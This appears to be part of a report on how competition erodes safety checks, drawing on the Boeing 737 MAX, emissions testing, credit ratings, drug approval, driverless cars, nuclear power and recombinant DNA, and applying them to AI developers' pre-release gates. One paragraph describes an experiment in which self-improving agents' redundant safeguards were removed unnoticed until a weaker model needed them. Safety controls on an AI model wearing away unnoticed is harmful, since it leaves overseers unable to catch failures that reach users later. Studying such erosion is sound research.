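The breach became known quickly and was easy to trace to OpenAI. If any failures hurt a developer's competitive position, ones like that do. A careless developer can stay ahead when its failures are rare, delayed or shared by everyone.

Suppose a disaster has a 0.1% chance of happening in each generation and would set the developer back ten years. The average loss is 3.65 days per generation, so skipping a 14-day check looks worthwhile. Over 30 generations, a developer that skips the check saves 420 days and has a 97% chance of avoiding the disaster. If it does avoid it, anyone judging by results would conclude that rivals who ran the check had wasted their time. Even 14 days of testing may not be enough to rule out such a rare failure, because that takes a very large number of trials, as we explained in an earlier section.

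A fault doesn't slow the developer down during the race if it appears after the race is decided. With *q* at 20% and *R* at 90 days, skipping the check saves 14 days but loses 18 on average. If only half of the faults appear before the race is decided, the average loss during the race is nine days, so skipping the check saves more time than it loses.

*Masked Erosion* (2026) shows how a fault can stay hidden. Its agents had four written safeguards against the same harm, and the researchers deleted them one at a time as the agents improved themselves. A deletion did no visible harm while another safeguard still worked, so the gate evaluated it based on its effect on ordinary tasks. Even a gate that tested for actual harm did not preserve the spare safeguards. The harm appeared later, when the researchers switched to a weaker model that needed them. Locking the safety instructions preserved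 the safeguards, as did testing what happened with one safeguard removed. The experiment covers only two settings, and it can't estimate how often this happens in practice because the researchers made the deletions themselves.

Competitive pressure can cause hidden risks to build up across an economy. In Murray's *Seeing real value from AI*, the MIT researcher Christian Catalini argues that companies deploy AI systems before people have fully checked them because producing work has become much cheaper than verifying it. He compares the result to a debt that will eventually come due. The resulting harm may not fall on the companies that skipped the checks.

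The break-even rule includes only the developer's own losses. OpenAI reported that the July breach did not affect its customers' data or the availability of its products, while Hugging Face had to deal with intruders in its systems. In the example of the rare disaster, a check that takes 2.3 days is worthwhile for a developer that bears the whole expected loss of 3.65 days. If nine-tenths of the harm falls on other people, the developer's own expected loss drops to 0.37 days, and the check is no longer worthwhile for the developer.

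An accident that also harms rivals penalizes the careless developer even less, because a developer falls behind only if it loses more time than its rivals do. If an accident leads governments to halt the whole industry for a year, the careless developer keeps its lead. An accident after the race is over cannot help a careful developer catch up, and a sufficiently bad one would destroy the winner along with everyone else.

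## In which other industries did safety checks give way under competition?

Companies in other industries have also had to choose between strict checks and keeping up with rivals. Boeing played down a dangerous new system on its 737 MAX airliner while racing to match Airbus. Vehicle testing stations in New York passed more cars when they had more competitors nearby. Researchers have found similar declines in standards among credit rating agencies and mortgage lenders, but it is less clear that competition caused them.

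### The Boeing 737 MAX

Before airlines in the United States can fly a new aircraft model, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to certify that it is safe. The FAA delegates much of the checking to the manufacturer's own employees, called Authorized Representatives, who act on the agency's behalf.

*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) gives a detailed account of what went wrong. The Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote it after an 18-month investigation. In December 2010, Airbus launched the A320neo, whose new engines were expected to improve fuel efficiency by up to 15%. A month later, the head of Boeing's airliner business told employees that Boeing would probably design a new small plane instead of putting new engines on the 737. But that spring American Airlines, which had bought only Boeing planes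 for more than a decade, warned Boeing that it was about to order hundreds from Airbus.

Boeing then decided to update the 737 after all. An update would take less time than a new plane, and one analyst estimated that it would cost about $3 billion instead of $10 billion. In July 2011, American agreed to buy 260 planes from Airbus and 200 from Boeing. 100 of the Boeing planes were to be the updated 737, later named the MAX.

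Boeing also wanted airlines to be able to move pilots from the previous 737 to the MAX without training them in a simulator. In its contract with Southwest Airlines, it promised a discount of at least $1 million per plane if the FAA required simulator training. Southwest had ordered 200 planes and had an option on 191 more, so such a requirement would have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million.

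The MAX's larger engines made it less stable in some conditions. Boeing therefore added MCAS, software that could push the plane's nose down without any command from the pilots. It relied on a single sensor on the outside of the plane. Boeing had several chances to recognize the danger:

- **November 2012:** In a simulator, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and called the result catastrophic. Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds.
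- **June 2013:** Employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might mean "a greater certification and training impact". An Authorized Representative agreed.
- **December 2015:** A Representative asked whether the failure of one sensor could make MCAS malfunction. Boeing kept the single-sensor design.
- **March 2016:** Boeing gave MCAS more power at low speeds and did not repeat its analysis of possible failures. Hours later, FAA officials who did not know about the change let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' manual.

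The committee found no evidence that any of the four Representatives who knew about the simulator test told the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey of its Representatives, 39% of respondents said they perceived "undue pressure". The FAA accepted about two hours of computer-based training for pilots and certified the plane in March 2017.

On October 29, 2018, a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS more than 20 times on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia. The plane crashed, killing all 189 people on board. That December, the FAA estimated that the MAX fleet could have 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed MCAS, but it let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. On March 10, 2019, another faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, and all 157 people on board died. Regulators around the world then grounded the MAX for at least 18 months.

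The worst harm fell on the 346 people killed in the two crashes, but Boeing also lost billions of dollars, according to *Boeing crashes were the “horrific culmination” of multiple mistakes, House report says* (Levin, 2020). Those losses came late. The MAX had become the best-selling jet in Boeing's history before the first crash, and Boeing's shares rose from $383 three weeks before that crash to $440 nine days before the second.

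The break-even rule from the previous section applies here too. If avoiding simulator training saves $400 million but risks a loss of, say, $4 billion, doing so is worthwhile for the company only if the chance of that loss is below 10%. Boeing's managers probably thought the chance was much lower.

Competition clearly influenced the schedule and the training target. Boeing's managers changed their plans because they were about to lose a major customer, and the Southwest contract gave them a financial reason to avoid simulator training. In 2013 they rejected an engineer's request for a backup speed indicator, partly because of its cost and partly because it might have led the FAA to require simulator training.

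Other causes may have mattered as much. Current and former employees told the committee that financial targets had gradually taken priority over engineering since Boeing's 1997 merger with its rival McDonnell Douglas. Boeing could easily have afforded the simulator training, since it spent $43.1 billion buying back its own shares between 2013 and 2019, more than 100 times the largest discount it might have owed Southwest.

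Boeing had similar problems with the 787 Dreamliner, a larger plane that did not compete with the A320neo. Regulators grounded the 787 in January 2013 because of battery fires, and investigators later found weak FAA oversight and flawed safety assumptions. The race with Airbus also does not explain why Boeing kept quiet about a defect it found in August 2017, five months after the MAX was certified. A cockpit alert for conflicting sensor readings did not work on more than 80% of MAX planes. Boeing planned to wait until 2020 to fix it and did not tell the airlines until after the first crash.

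Airbus was competing for the same customers, so competition alone cannot explain why this happened at Boeing. Most likely, competition made Boeing more tempted to weaken the check, and the FAA made this easy by relying on Boeing's own employees.

### Emissions tests in New York

Vehicle emissions testing provides better statistical evidence because thousands of stations do the same job but face different amounts of competition. In New York State, licensed private stations test cars for a fixed fee of about $27 in the New York City area and $11 elsewhere. Since stations can't lower the price, one way to attract drivers is to pass cars that should fail.

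The test fee matters less to a station than a regular customer's repair work, which can be worth thousands of dollars a year. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) found that drivers were 11% less likely to return to a station the next year if it had failed their car. A strict station therefore loses business to more lenient neighbors, as the selection argument predicts.

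The researchers analyzed 28,001,355 tests at 11,423 stations from 2007 to 2010. They counted each station's rivals within 0.2 miles and compared pass rates, adjusting for each car's make, model, age and mileage, and for the year and area. Each additional rival raised the pass rate by 0.089 percentage points. About 7% of cars failed, so one more rival turned roughly one failure in 80 into a pass. The first rival had about three times the average effect, and the pass rate kept rising until about the sixth.

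The test reads a car's onboard computer, so stations can cheat by erasing the stored faults beforehand. Doing this also resets several indicators that show whether the computer has had time to check the car. The trick is easier on cars from model years 1996 to 2000, which can pass with two of these indicators unset, than on newer cars, which can have only one unset.

Bennett and colleagues used this difference, among others, to test whether competition was really the cause.

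| Cars or stations | Change in pass rate for each additional nearby rival |
|---|---|
| Cars from 1996 to 2000 | +0.254 points |
| Cars from 2001 or later | About zero |
| Stations in their first year | +0.293 points |
| Established stations | +0.073 points |
| Stations that test only their own organization's vehicles | No increase |
| Luxury cars | About zero |

The effect disappeared for newer cars and luxury cars, on which the trick was harder, and for stations that had no outside customers to lose. Owners of luxury cars are also less likely than other drivers to switch stations. If stations with many nearby competitors had simply tested cleaner cars, their pass rates should have been higher for newer and luxury cars too.

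New stations responded most strongly to competition, perhaps because they had the most to gain from it. About 40% of them stopped testing within a year, so many were like the trailing developer in the previous section, which could gain by gambling.

These comparisons are convincing evidence that competition caused some of the cheating, although Bennett and colleagues caution that they can't prove it because competition did not vary at random. Competition is probably not the main cause, however. The researchers estimate that rivals within 0.2 miles led to at least 39,000 extra passes over four years, equal to about 2% of the number of failures. Studies of an older test that was easier to manipulate suggest that stations wrongly pass 20% to 50% of the cars that should fail. If that were also true here, those 39,000 passes would be less than a tenth of the cheating. The full effect of competition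 is larger, because drivers can travel more than 0.2 miles to find a lenient station.

Because of the cheating, the public breathed dirtier air. Bennett and colleagues suggest that the extra passes caused as much pollution as a million average cars. Their estimate is probably too high, because they assume every wrongly passed car was among the dirtiest 1% on the road.

The stations faced little risk of losing their licenses. New York carried out nearly 7,000 audits in 2010 but revoked only 66 licenses and suspended 109, a total equal to less than 2% of the stations in the study.

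### Credit ratings

A credit rating grades how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Many pension funds can buy only bonds with an "investment grade" rating, and regulators use ratings to decide how much capital banks and insurers must hold. The rating therefore works as a gate between a company and many potential lenders. But the company usually pays for the rating, and a higher one lowers its borrowing costs.

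Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) dominated the credit rating business until Fitch expanded through mergers. In the median industry, Fitch issued less than a tenth of corporate bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. In *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn (2011) used differences in Fitch's growth across industries to study how competition affected the ratings that Moody's and S&P gave between 1995 and 2006.

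When Fitch's market share was 14 percentage points higher, a typical difference in the data, the average credit rating was higher by as much as if about one company in five had been rated one step higher. When Becker and Milbourn followed the same companies over time and adjusted for changes in their finances, the effect fell to about one company in nine and was only weakly statistically significant. For individual bonds, the effect was about one in 17.

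The decline in accuracy was more serious. Many investors relied on the investment-grade cutoff, which was much less informative where Fitch's share was high. In one analysis, companies rated below the cutoff were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies rated above it when Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely when it was high.

Becker and Milbourn think a good reputation became less valuable to rating agencies. An agency that rates strictly may displease its customers now, but it keeps investors' trust and so protects its future business. It has less reason to protect that business if a new rival is likely to take part of it. Mistakes also take a long time to discover, because agencies often rate a bond 10 or 20 years before it has to be repaid.

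Investors who relied on the ratings bore the risk, especially those who lacked the expertise to judge a company themselves. Becker and Milbourn did not measure these investors' losses. They also left out mortgage-backed securities, so their study cannot show that competition from Fitch caused the rating failures of the financial crisis.

They tested several other explanations for their results. One was that Fitch had grown fastest in industries where defaults were hard to predict, but companies' accounts predicted defaults at least as well in those industries. Another was that companies had shopped around for the highest rating. But S&P and Moody's rated nearly all corporate bonds sold publicly in the United States, whether or not the company paid, so a company could add a Fitch rating but could not avoid the other two.

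A harder problem is that an unobserved change in an industry could have both helped Fitch and raised ratings. Bae, Kang and Wang took up this problem in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015), which re-examined the evidence. Becker and Milbourn also have no evidence as convincing as the comparison between older and newer cars, so their case for blaming competition is weaker than the one for emissions testing.

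The effect may also depend on who the new rival is. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* examines ratings of governments from 2000 to 2016. S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share. They gave lower ratings after a smaller agency, DBRS, gained market share, even though DBRS seems to have been lenient to win business. The paper also finds that pressure from regulators made agencies less inclined to inflate ratings.

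### Mortgage lending

Mortgage lenders check whether applicants are likely to repay and reject those who are not. In the years before the American subprime mortgage crisis, lenders relaxed these checks and made many loans to people with poor credit. Economists have disagreed about how much competition contributed to this, and one team changed its emphasis as its research progressed.

In an early draft of *Credit Booms and Lending Standards*, Dell'Ariccia, Igan and Laeven (2008) reported that lending standards fell when large new lenders entered a local market. Standards fell more in places with bigger credit booms, faster-rising house prices and more securitization, in which lenders sell their loans to investors. In a 2009 version, Dell'Ariccia and colleagues still found that new lenders had contributed to the decline, even after adjusting for house prices and securitization.

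In the 2012 journal version, Dell'Ariccia and colleagues instead emphasize demand from borrowers. Lenders rejected relatively fewer applicants in areas where demand for credit grew faster, and they gave less weight there to the size of a loan relative to the applicant's income. These results held after the researchers adjusted for house prices, securitization and other influences on the supply of loans.

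This makes the mortgage case weak evidence about competition. New lenders probably prefer to enter markets where demand is growing, so the effect of a new rival is hard to separate from the effect of a rise in applicants. A lender with no new rivals might still have relaxed its standards during the boom.

Securitization could explain lax mortgage lending at least as well as competition does. A lender that keeps a loan loses money if the borrower defaults, so it has a reason to be careful. If it sells the loan, the investors who buy it take most of that loss. Rising house prices also delayed the consequences, because borrowers who could not keep up the payments could often sell the house or refinance. When prices stopped rising, many borrowers lost their homes and investors lost money on the loans.

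### What the failures have in common

| Case | Who did the check | When the harm became clear | Who bore it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 737 MAX | Boeing employees acting for the FAA | Six years after the worrying simulator test | Passengers and crew, and later Boeing |
| Emissions tests | A station that the driver chose and paid | Gradually, and rarely traceable to one test | People who breathed the polluted air |
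| Credit ratings | An agency that the bond issuer paid | Often years later, when a company defaulted | Investors |
| Mortgages | A lender that the borrower chose | After house prices stopped rising | Borrowers and the investors who bought the loans |

In all four cases, the party facing the check chose, paid or employed the checker. The harm came late, and much of it fell on other people. But the table includes only checks that weakened, so it can't show how often checks with the same features keep working. The next section covers industries in which careful firms kept their standards.

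The stations that test only their own organization's vehicles are an exception. Their testers work for the vehicles' owner, and the pollution harms other people, yet these stations did not become more lenient when there were more stations nearby. With no rivals nearby, their pass rate was 4.3 percentage points lower than that of stations open to the public, after the usual adjustments. Some of the gap may reflect harder use of the vehicles. Still, it suggests that employing your own checker is most dangerous when a failed check also loses you business. A frontier developer that tests its own upgrades is closer to Boeing in this respect, because each failed check makes it lose time to its rivals.

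Becker and Milbourn cite research in which more competition improved stock analysts' work. Analysts' income comes indirectly from the investors who use their recommendations, and those investors soon see whether short-term predictions were right. Competition can therefore strengthen a check when its users pay for it and can quickly see how accurate it is.

Theory also gives reasons to doubt that competition always leads to misconduct. *Competition and Misconduct* (Thanassoulis, 2023) shows that a market with many small firms can resist misconduct if firms respond to new rivals by specializing, or if the misconduct provokes an emotional reaction. Frontier AI has only a few large developers, so this result does not apply to it directly.

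The design of the test also matters. Nearby rivals had almost no effect on pass rates for cars from 2001 or later, although the same stations tested them for the same kinds of customers. For these cars, the state allowed only one unset indicator instead of two, which made one method of cheating harder. Stations still competed, but this small change seems to have removed most of what they could gain by being lenient.

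None of these industries abandoned its checks. The FAA still certified planes, New York's stations still failed 7% of cars, and rating agencies and lenders still turned down some borrowers. Where researchers could measure the effect of competition, it was modest. A few more cars passed, and some companies' ratings rose by a step. But even a modest weakening can do great harm if it affects the part of the check that would have caught a fatal flaw, as it did with the 737 MAX.

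## In which other industries did careful firms hold their ground?

Strict checks have survived in several fields where companies or scientists were competing. Since 1962, American drug companies have had to prove that new drugs work. In 1974, biologists stopped some of their most exciting experiments until they could agree on safety rules. After the accident at Three Mile Island, nuclear operators let engineers from other companies inspect their plants. Nearly everyone in these three fields faced the same rule. Waymo, by contrast, spent years being stricter than its direct rivals. It introduced its driverless taxis in stages and outlasted two rivals that took more risks.

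### Drug approval in the United States

A company may not sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. The FDA reviews the company's reports of its own clinical studies rather than testing the drug itself, as the medical review *U.S. Food and Drug Administration* explains.

Before 1962 a company had to submit evidence that its drug was safe, but the application took effect after 60 days if the FDA did not object. In September 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, kept asking for better evidence, and each request restarted the 60 days. In late 1961 doctors linked thalidomide to severe birth defects. It harmed about 10,000 babies worldwide, very few of them American. Congress then passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments, which require companies to prove that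 a drug works and to wait for the FDA's approval.

The economist Sam Peltzman concluded in 1973 that the amendments had greatly slowed the arrival of new drugs without measurably improving safety. A year later, William Wardell described a "drug lag" between the United States and other developed countries. *Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It* cites both in arguing that delay kills patients, and adds that the right standard of proof depends on the disease. The usual threshold gives an ineffective drug a 2.5% chance of passing. The essay cites an optimal chance of 24% to 28% for pancreatic cancer, since dying patients lose far more when a drug that works is rejected than when one that doesn't is approved.

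Even if the drug lag harmed patients, as critics argue, it did not help careless companies overtake careful ones, because every company that wanted American customers needed the same approval. A company could start selling earlier in another country, but so could its competitors.

The pressure fell on the FDA instead. Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay fees that let the agency hire more reviewers, and the agency commits to deadlines. It aims to decide on 90% of new drugs within ten months, or six months for priority drugs. The average review time dropped from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

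*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) compared drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before a review deadline with drugs it approved at other times. In the original analysis, the last-minute drugs had 5.5 times the odds of later leaving the market for safety reasons. The plausible range was wide, from 1.3 to 27.8, because few drugs are ever withdrawn. FDA staff disputed some of the data, which led to a correction, but a later survey of the research, *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, still reports the link. Deadlines may not have caused all of the difference, because reviewers probably take longest over the drugs that worry them most.

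Reviewers facing a deadline may have to decide before they are sure. A waiting period like Anthropic's removes that pressure for its duration.

Congress and the FDA have also created many faster routes to approval. *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals* found that more than half of the products approved from 1980 to 2022 used at least one special designation or expedited pathway. Since 1992, more than one new drug in ten has won accelerated approval based on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement such as tumor size used in place of the outcomes patients care about.

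A legal gate also depends on honest evidence and enough staff. *Consequences to patients, clinicians, and manufacturers* reports that three companies paid $1.7 billion in criminal fines, partly for failing to tell the FDA and doctors about serious reactions to four drugs. In April 2025 the FDA cut about 3,500 positions, more than one in six, according to *Innovative strategies for early detection of cardiotoxicity*. The approval requirement has lasted more than 60 years, but its strictness has varied a good deal.

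### Driverless cars

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, tests its cars on closed courses, then in phases on public roads, and admits passengers gradually. Compton (2026) reports in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* that on September 2, 2026, it began opening rides in Denver, San Diego and Tampa to people who had signed up. Six weeks later, anyone in San Diego or Tampa could order a ride, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026). State permits set some of the limits, but much of this caution is Waymo's choice.

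Uber moved faster. In March 2018 one of its test cars killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at a phone. Uber had recently cut the crew of each car from two people to one, and had set the car's factory-fitted emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber stopped testing on public roads for nine months, and sold its self-driving business in 2020.

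Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, competed with Waymo for passengers. In August 2023 California let both companies charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. On October 2, a human driver hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her and dragged her about 20 feet. Three weeks later California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because officials believed the company had withheld video of the dragging. General Motors stopped funding the taxis in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on Cruise.

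Waymo's weekly rides kept growing, from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. In *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, Hubbard (2026) calculates from state data that Waymo gave about 357,000 rides a week in California alone in September 2026. By November it operated in 15 cities.

A bad upgrade, in the break-even rule's terms, stopped Uber's road testing for nine months and contributed to the end of Cruise. The harm was immediate and it was clear whose car had caused it, so California could suspend Cruise while allowing Waymo to continue.

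Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, with 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance. That is about three such crashes instead of 58. The analysis is the company's own and covers only surface streets. *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that some safety advocates consider Waymo's data incomplete.

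Deaths are so rare that even this record is weak evidence about Waymo's death rate. If Waymo had driven all those miles without a fatal crash, the 95% upper limit on its rate would still be about 1.1 per 100 million miles, roughly the death rate on American roads.

The staged expansion did not catch every fault, either. In November 2025 Waymo finished installing a software fix to stop its cars from passing stopped school buses. A year later, federal regulators opened a query into whether it had worked, because most of the reported incidents had happened after the fix (The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*).

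On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo from freeways after its cars repeatedly drove into construction zones (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo paused freeway rides everywhere. It was the company's second freeway halt in California that year (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo also recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). But because Waymo had introduced freeway driving separately, in only five areas, regulators could stop it without shutting down the rest of the service.

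Alphabet's money could explain Waymo's survival just as well as Waymo's caution does. Waymo began as a Google project in 2009 and did not open fully driverless rides to the general public until 2020. Few companies could have paid for such a long period of development. Argo AI had no accident like Uber's or Cruise's, but it closed in 2022 because its backers, Ford and Volkswagen, no longer wanted to pay for technology so far from making a profit. Waymo still needs a lot of money. Hubbard reports that it drives nearly half of its California miles without a passenger, and Hawkins mentions a report that it was seeking more than $15 billion from investors.

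Waymo probably needed both money and caution, since Cruise failed despite its funding and Argo failed despite its care. Alphabet's funding let Waymo move slowly, and avoiding a disastrous crash let it keep its permits. Three or four companies are too few to measure how much each factor mattered, and rivals such as Amazon's Zoox may yet overtake Waymo.

### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, a minor malfunction at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania led to a partial meltdown. Kemeny (1979), who chaired the presidential commission that investigated the accident, describes how it had repercussions over most of the world in *An extremely small malfunction ... and then something terrible happened*.

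Other operators suffered too. The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission stopped issuing operating licenses for new reactors for about a year. The undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island stayed shut until 1985. Federal law also makes all reactor owners contribute if an accident at one reactor costs more than its owner's insurance covers.

The electricity companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) before the end of 1979. Its teams, which include engineers from other companies, visit each plant about every two years, watch how the staff run it and grade the results. INPO keeps its reports confidential, but the companies' heads learn how their plants compare. An inspection resembles a non-blocking gate because the plant normally keeps running, so the check causes little delay.

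In *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees draws on more than a hundred interviews to explain how this changed the industry. Rees describes safety practices before the accident as appalling and INPO as a powerful force for improvement. The title refers to the risk that one operator's accident could ruin the others.

A careless company has little reason to reform if its rivals also suffer from its failures. But those rivals have a strong reason to stop it, as long as they can see what it is doing and have some power over it.

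INPO sometimes lacked that power. For years it criticized the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then told the owner's board that senior management was to blame, and the top two executives left in 1988. Pressure from other companies seems to have worked best when the regulator could close a plant.

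The operators were also partly forced to reform. *THREE MILE ISLAND AND THE FEDERAL REFORM OF THE NUCLEAR POWER INDUSTRY* describes the federal rules introduced between 1979 and 1985 and partly credits the NRC's reforms with making the industry safer. Critics doubt that the improvement went far enough or lasted. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?*, a report by the watchdog group POGO, alleges that over nearly two decades the NRC let serious problems continue for years. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* describes a safety culture that Congress attacked in the 1990s.

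A larger problem with this case is that most operators were not competing for customers. They had regional monopolies, and state regulators usually let them recover their costs from customers. A company that spent more on safety therefore didn't lose customers to a rival selling cheaper electricity.

A better test began in the late 1990s, as about half of American reactors passed from regulated utilities to companies that sold power in competitive markets. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014), by the economist Catherine Hausman, compared them with the other reactors and found that safety did not get worse after the sales and improved on some measures. A reactor that stops after a fault earns nothing in a competitive market, so the new owners had a commercial reason to prevent faults. But INPO and the NRC were still inspecting the plants, so the result doesn't show what competition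 would have done without them.

### Recombinant DNA

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to combine bacterial genes with DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumors in hamsters. The microbiologist Robert Pollack telephoned to object that the combined DNA might end up in bacteria that live in the human gut (Fredrickson, 1991, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*). Berg decided not to put it into bacteria.

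Despite Berg's restraint, other researchers were soon doing the kind of experiment that worried Pollack. By the summer of 1973, Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and others had put a gene for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium, in the first cloning experiment. Stanford and the University of California later held a valuable patent on Cohen and Boyer's technique. Berg hardly lost out, since he shared a Nobel Prize in 1980.

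A shared rule worked better. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues, including Cohen and Boyer, asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make new toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself inside a cell. Many scientists protested, but the moratorium was "universally observed", according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

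The moratorium lasted about seven months. In February 1975 some 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California, and Fredrickson describes support for the moratorium as weakening quickly. James Watson, who had signed the original appeal, now wanted to end the moratorium without the detailed restrictions that one working group had proposed. On the last morning an overwhelming majority agreed that "the pause is over" and that work should continue with safeguards. The next day a committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, adopted the conference's statement as interim rules.

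Full guidelines followed in 1976. They required airlocks, protective clothing and showers on the way out for the most dangerous permitted experiments. For some work, researchers had to use weakened bacteria, of which only about one in 100 million could survive outside the laboratory.

The bioethicist LeRoy Walters, in the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir, estimates that all this delayed the field by two or three years at most. The risk of losing funding helped discourage cheating during that time, because the NIH and other federal agencies paid for most of the research. In 1980, Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, treated two patients with recombinant DNA without permission. The NIH penalized his existing grants and made new ones harder for him to get for three years.

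The other incentive was that scientists compete for credit, which they get by publishing how they made a discovery. A scientist who ran a forbidden experiment would therefore have gained little without admitting to it.

The guidelines constrained companies less, because companies did not depend on NIH grants and Congress never made the guidelines law. A few places, including Cambridge, Massachusetts, did pass their own ordinances, and Genentech and Eli Lilly voluntarily submitted some proposals for review. But in the 1978 race to make human insulin in bacteria, Genentech used a gene that chemists had built from scratch, which the strictest rules did not cover. A Harvard team working with natural DNA had to take its experiment to a high-security laboratory in England, and Genentech won. Stephen Hall tells the story in *Invisible Frontiers* (1987). The rules were probably not the only reason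 for the result, but they clearly caused the Harvard team a delay that Genentech avoided.

The NIH relaxed the rules mainly because the danger was smaller than scientists had feared. At a 1977 conference in Falmouth, Massachusetts, scientists concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become a dangerous germ. The NIH made substantial changes at the end of 1978, and by about 1982 little federal oversight remained. Fredrickson, the NIH director at the time, notes that the restrictions had also slowed the experiments that could measure the risk. An AI developer would have the same difficulty if its gate kept safety researchers from using a new model.

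### Would the same conditions protect an AI developer?

| Case | Time lost | Why careless rivals gained little | What upheld the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | An average review took 33 months in 1991 and 19 in 2001 | They needed the same approval | Law |
| Driverless cars | Probably years of slower expansion | Crashes cost them permits, time or funding | Waymo's own policy and state permits |
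| Nuclear power | Little, because plants usually ran during inspections | Most operators did not compete, and one accident threatened all | An industry agreement backed by a regulator |
| Recombinant DNA | Two or three years at most | They depended on the same funders and had to publish | A scientists' agreement, then conditions on grants |

A common rule is the most obvious protection, and self-improving AI mostly lacks one. Anthropic's 14-day wait binds only Anthropic, so it resembles Berg's decision in 1971 to postpone his own experiment more than the 1974 moratorium, which extended to other labs. The insulin race is also a reason to word a common rule carefully. If a rule covered new models but not large upgrades to the tools around them, developers could improve the tools instead, much as Genentech switched to a synthetic gene.

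Some harm from AI is as quick and easy to trace as a car crash. The Hugging Face breach was public within days, and OpenAI lost time over it. But a flaw that passes from one model to its successor may stay hidden for several generations, and outsiders may never learn which unchecked upgrade introduced it. A developer can also profit from an unchecked model without disclosing its use, whereas biologists could not profit from a secret experiment in the same way.

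Frontier developers share some risk, because a disaster at one of them could bring strict regulation on all of them or harm everyone directly. But they lack the nuclear industry's means of acting on that shared risk. Developers do not routinely let rivals' engineers inspect their internal research, and no regulator is prepared to close a laboratory that fails such an inspection.

Some AI developers are well funded. Alphabet, for example, owns both Google DeepMind and Waymo, and probably has the money to be as patient with DeepMind as with Waymo. A developer that relies on outside investors is closer to Argo's position. But even a rich developer may have less time than Waymo, which could enter a city after a competitor and still find passengers. If AI capability starts to grow faster than exponentially, a developer that arrives a few weeks late may not get another chance.

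Who pays whom may matter too. Drivers paid New York's emissions-testing stations and could take their business elsewhere, whereas the NIH paid the scientists it checked. Drug companies pay the FDA fees, but they can't choose a more lenient agency and still sell to Americans. An AI developer that tests its own upgrades has no outside checker, and its managers control the testers' budgets and want results quickly.

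None of these conditions guarantees that a check will hold. The check on the 737 MAX weakened even though the same certification law covered the plane and its competitors, Boeing was rich, and investigators could trace the crashes to the plane's software.

Choosing cases by their outcome also makes patterns look stronger than they are. If each of four unrelated features is present in half of all industries, there is a 23% chance that all four survivors will share at least one of them by luck. Careful companies that failed early are harder to find because few people write books about them.

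Comparisons within one industry are more reliable, such as those between older and newer cars in New York, or between drugs approved just before a deadline and drugs approved at other times. A rule that applies to every company can keep a careful one from being undercut, but these comparisons suggest that it works well only if the people who apply it have enough time and little room to be lenient.

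## What have AI developers done with their own gates under competition?

Frontier AI developers have mostly written their own gates. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy that committed it to pause if it couldn't make its models safe enough. It dropped that pledge in February 2026, arguing that the pledge made little sense unless rivals made it too. Nine months later it delayed training its next model anyway. Anthropic is still among the leaders and has no trouble raising money, but its gates have probably held it back too little to show whether a developer with a strict gate could keep up with rivals.

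### What became of the pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally set capability thresholds and the safeguards a model would need at each one. If the safeguards weren't ready in time, the company would stop developing and releasing models. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks.

The pledge always had an exception. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The October 2024 version widened the exception, so that a single developer about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards was enough to release Anthropic from the pledge. However, the company also promised to press the US government to act.

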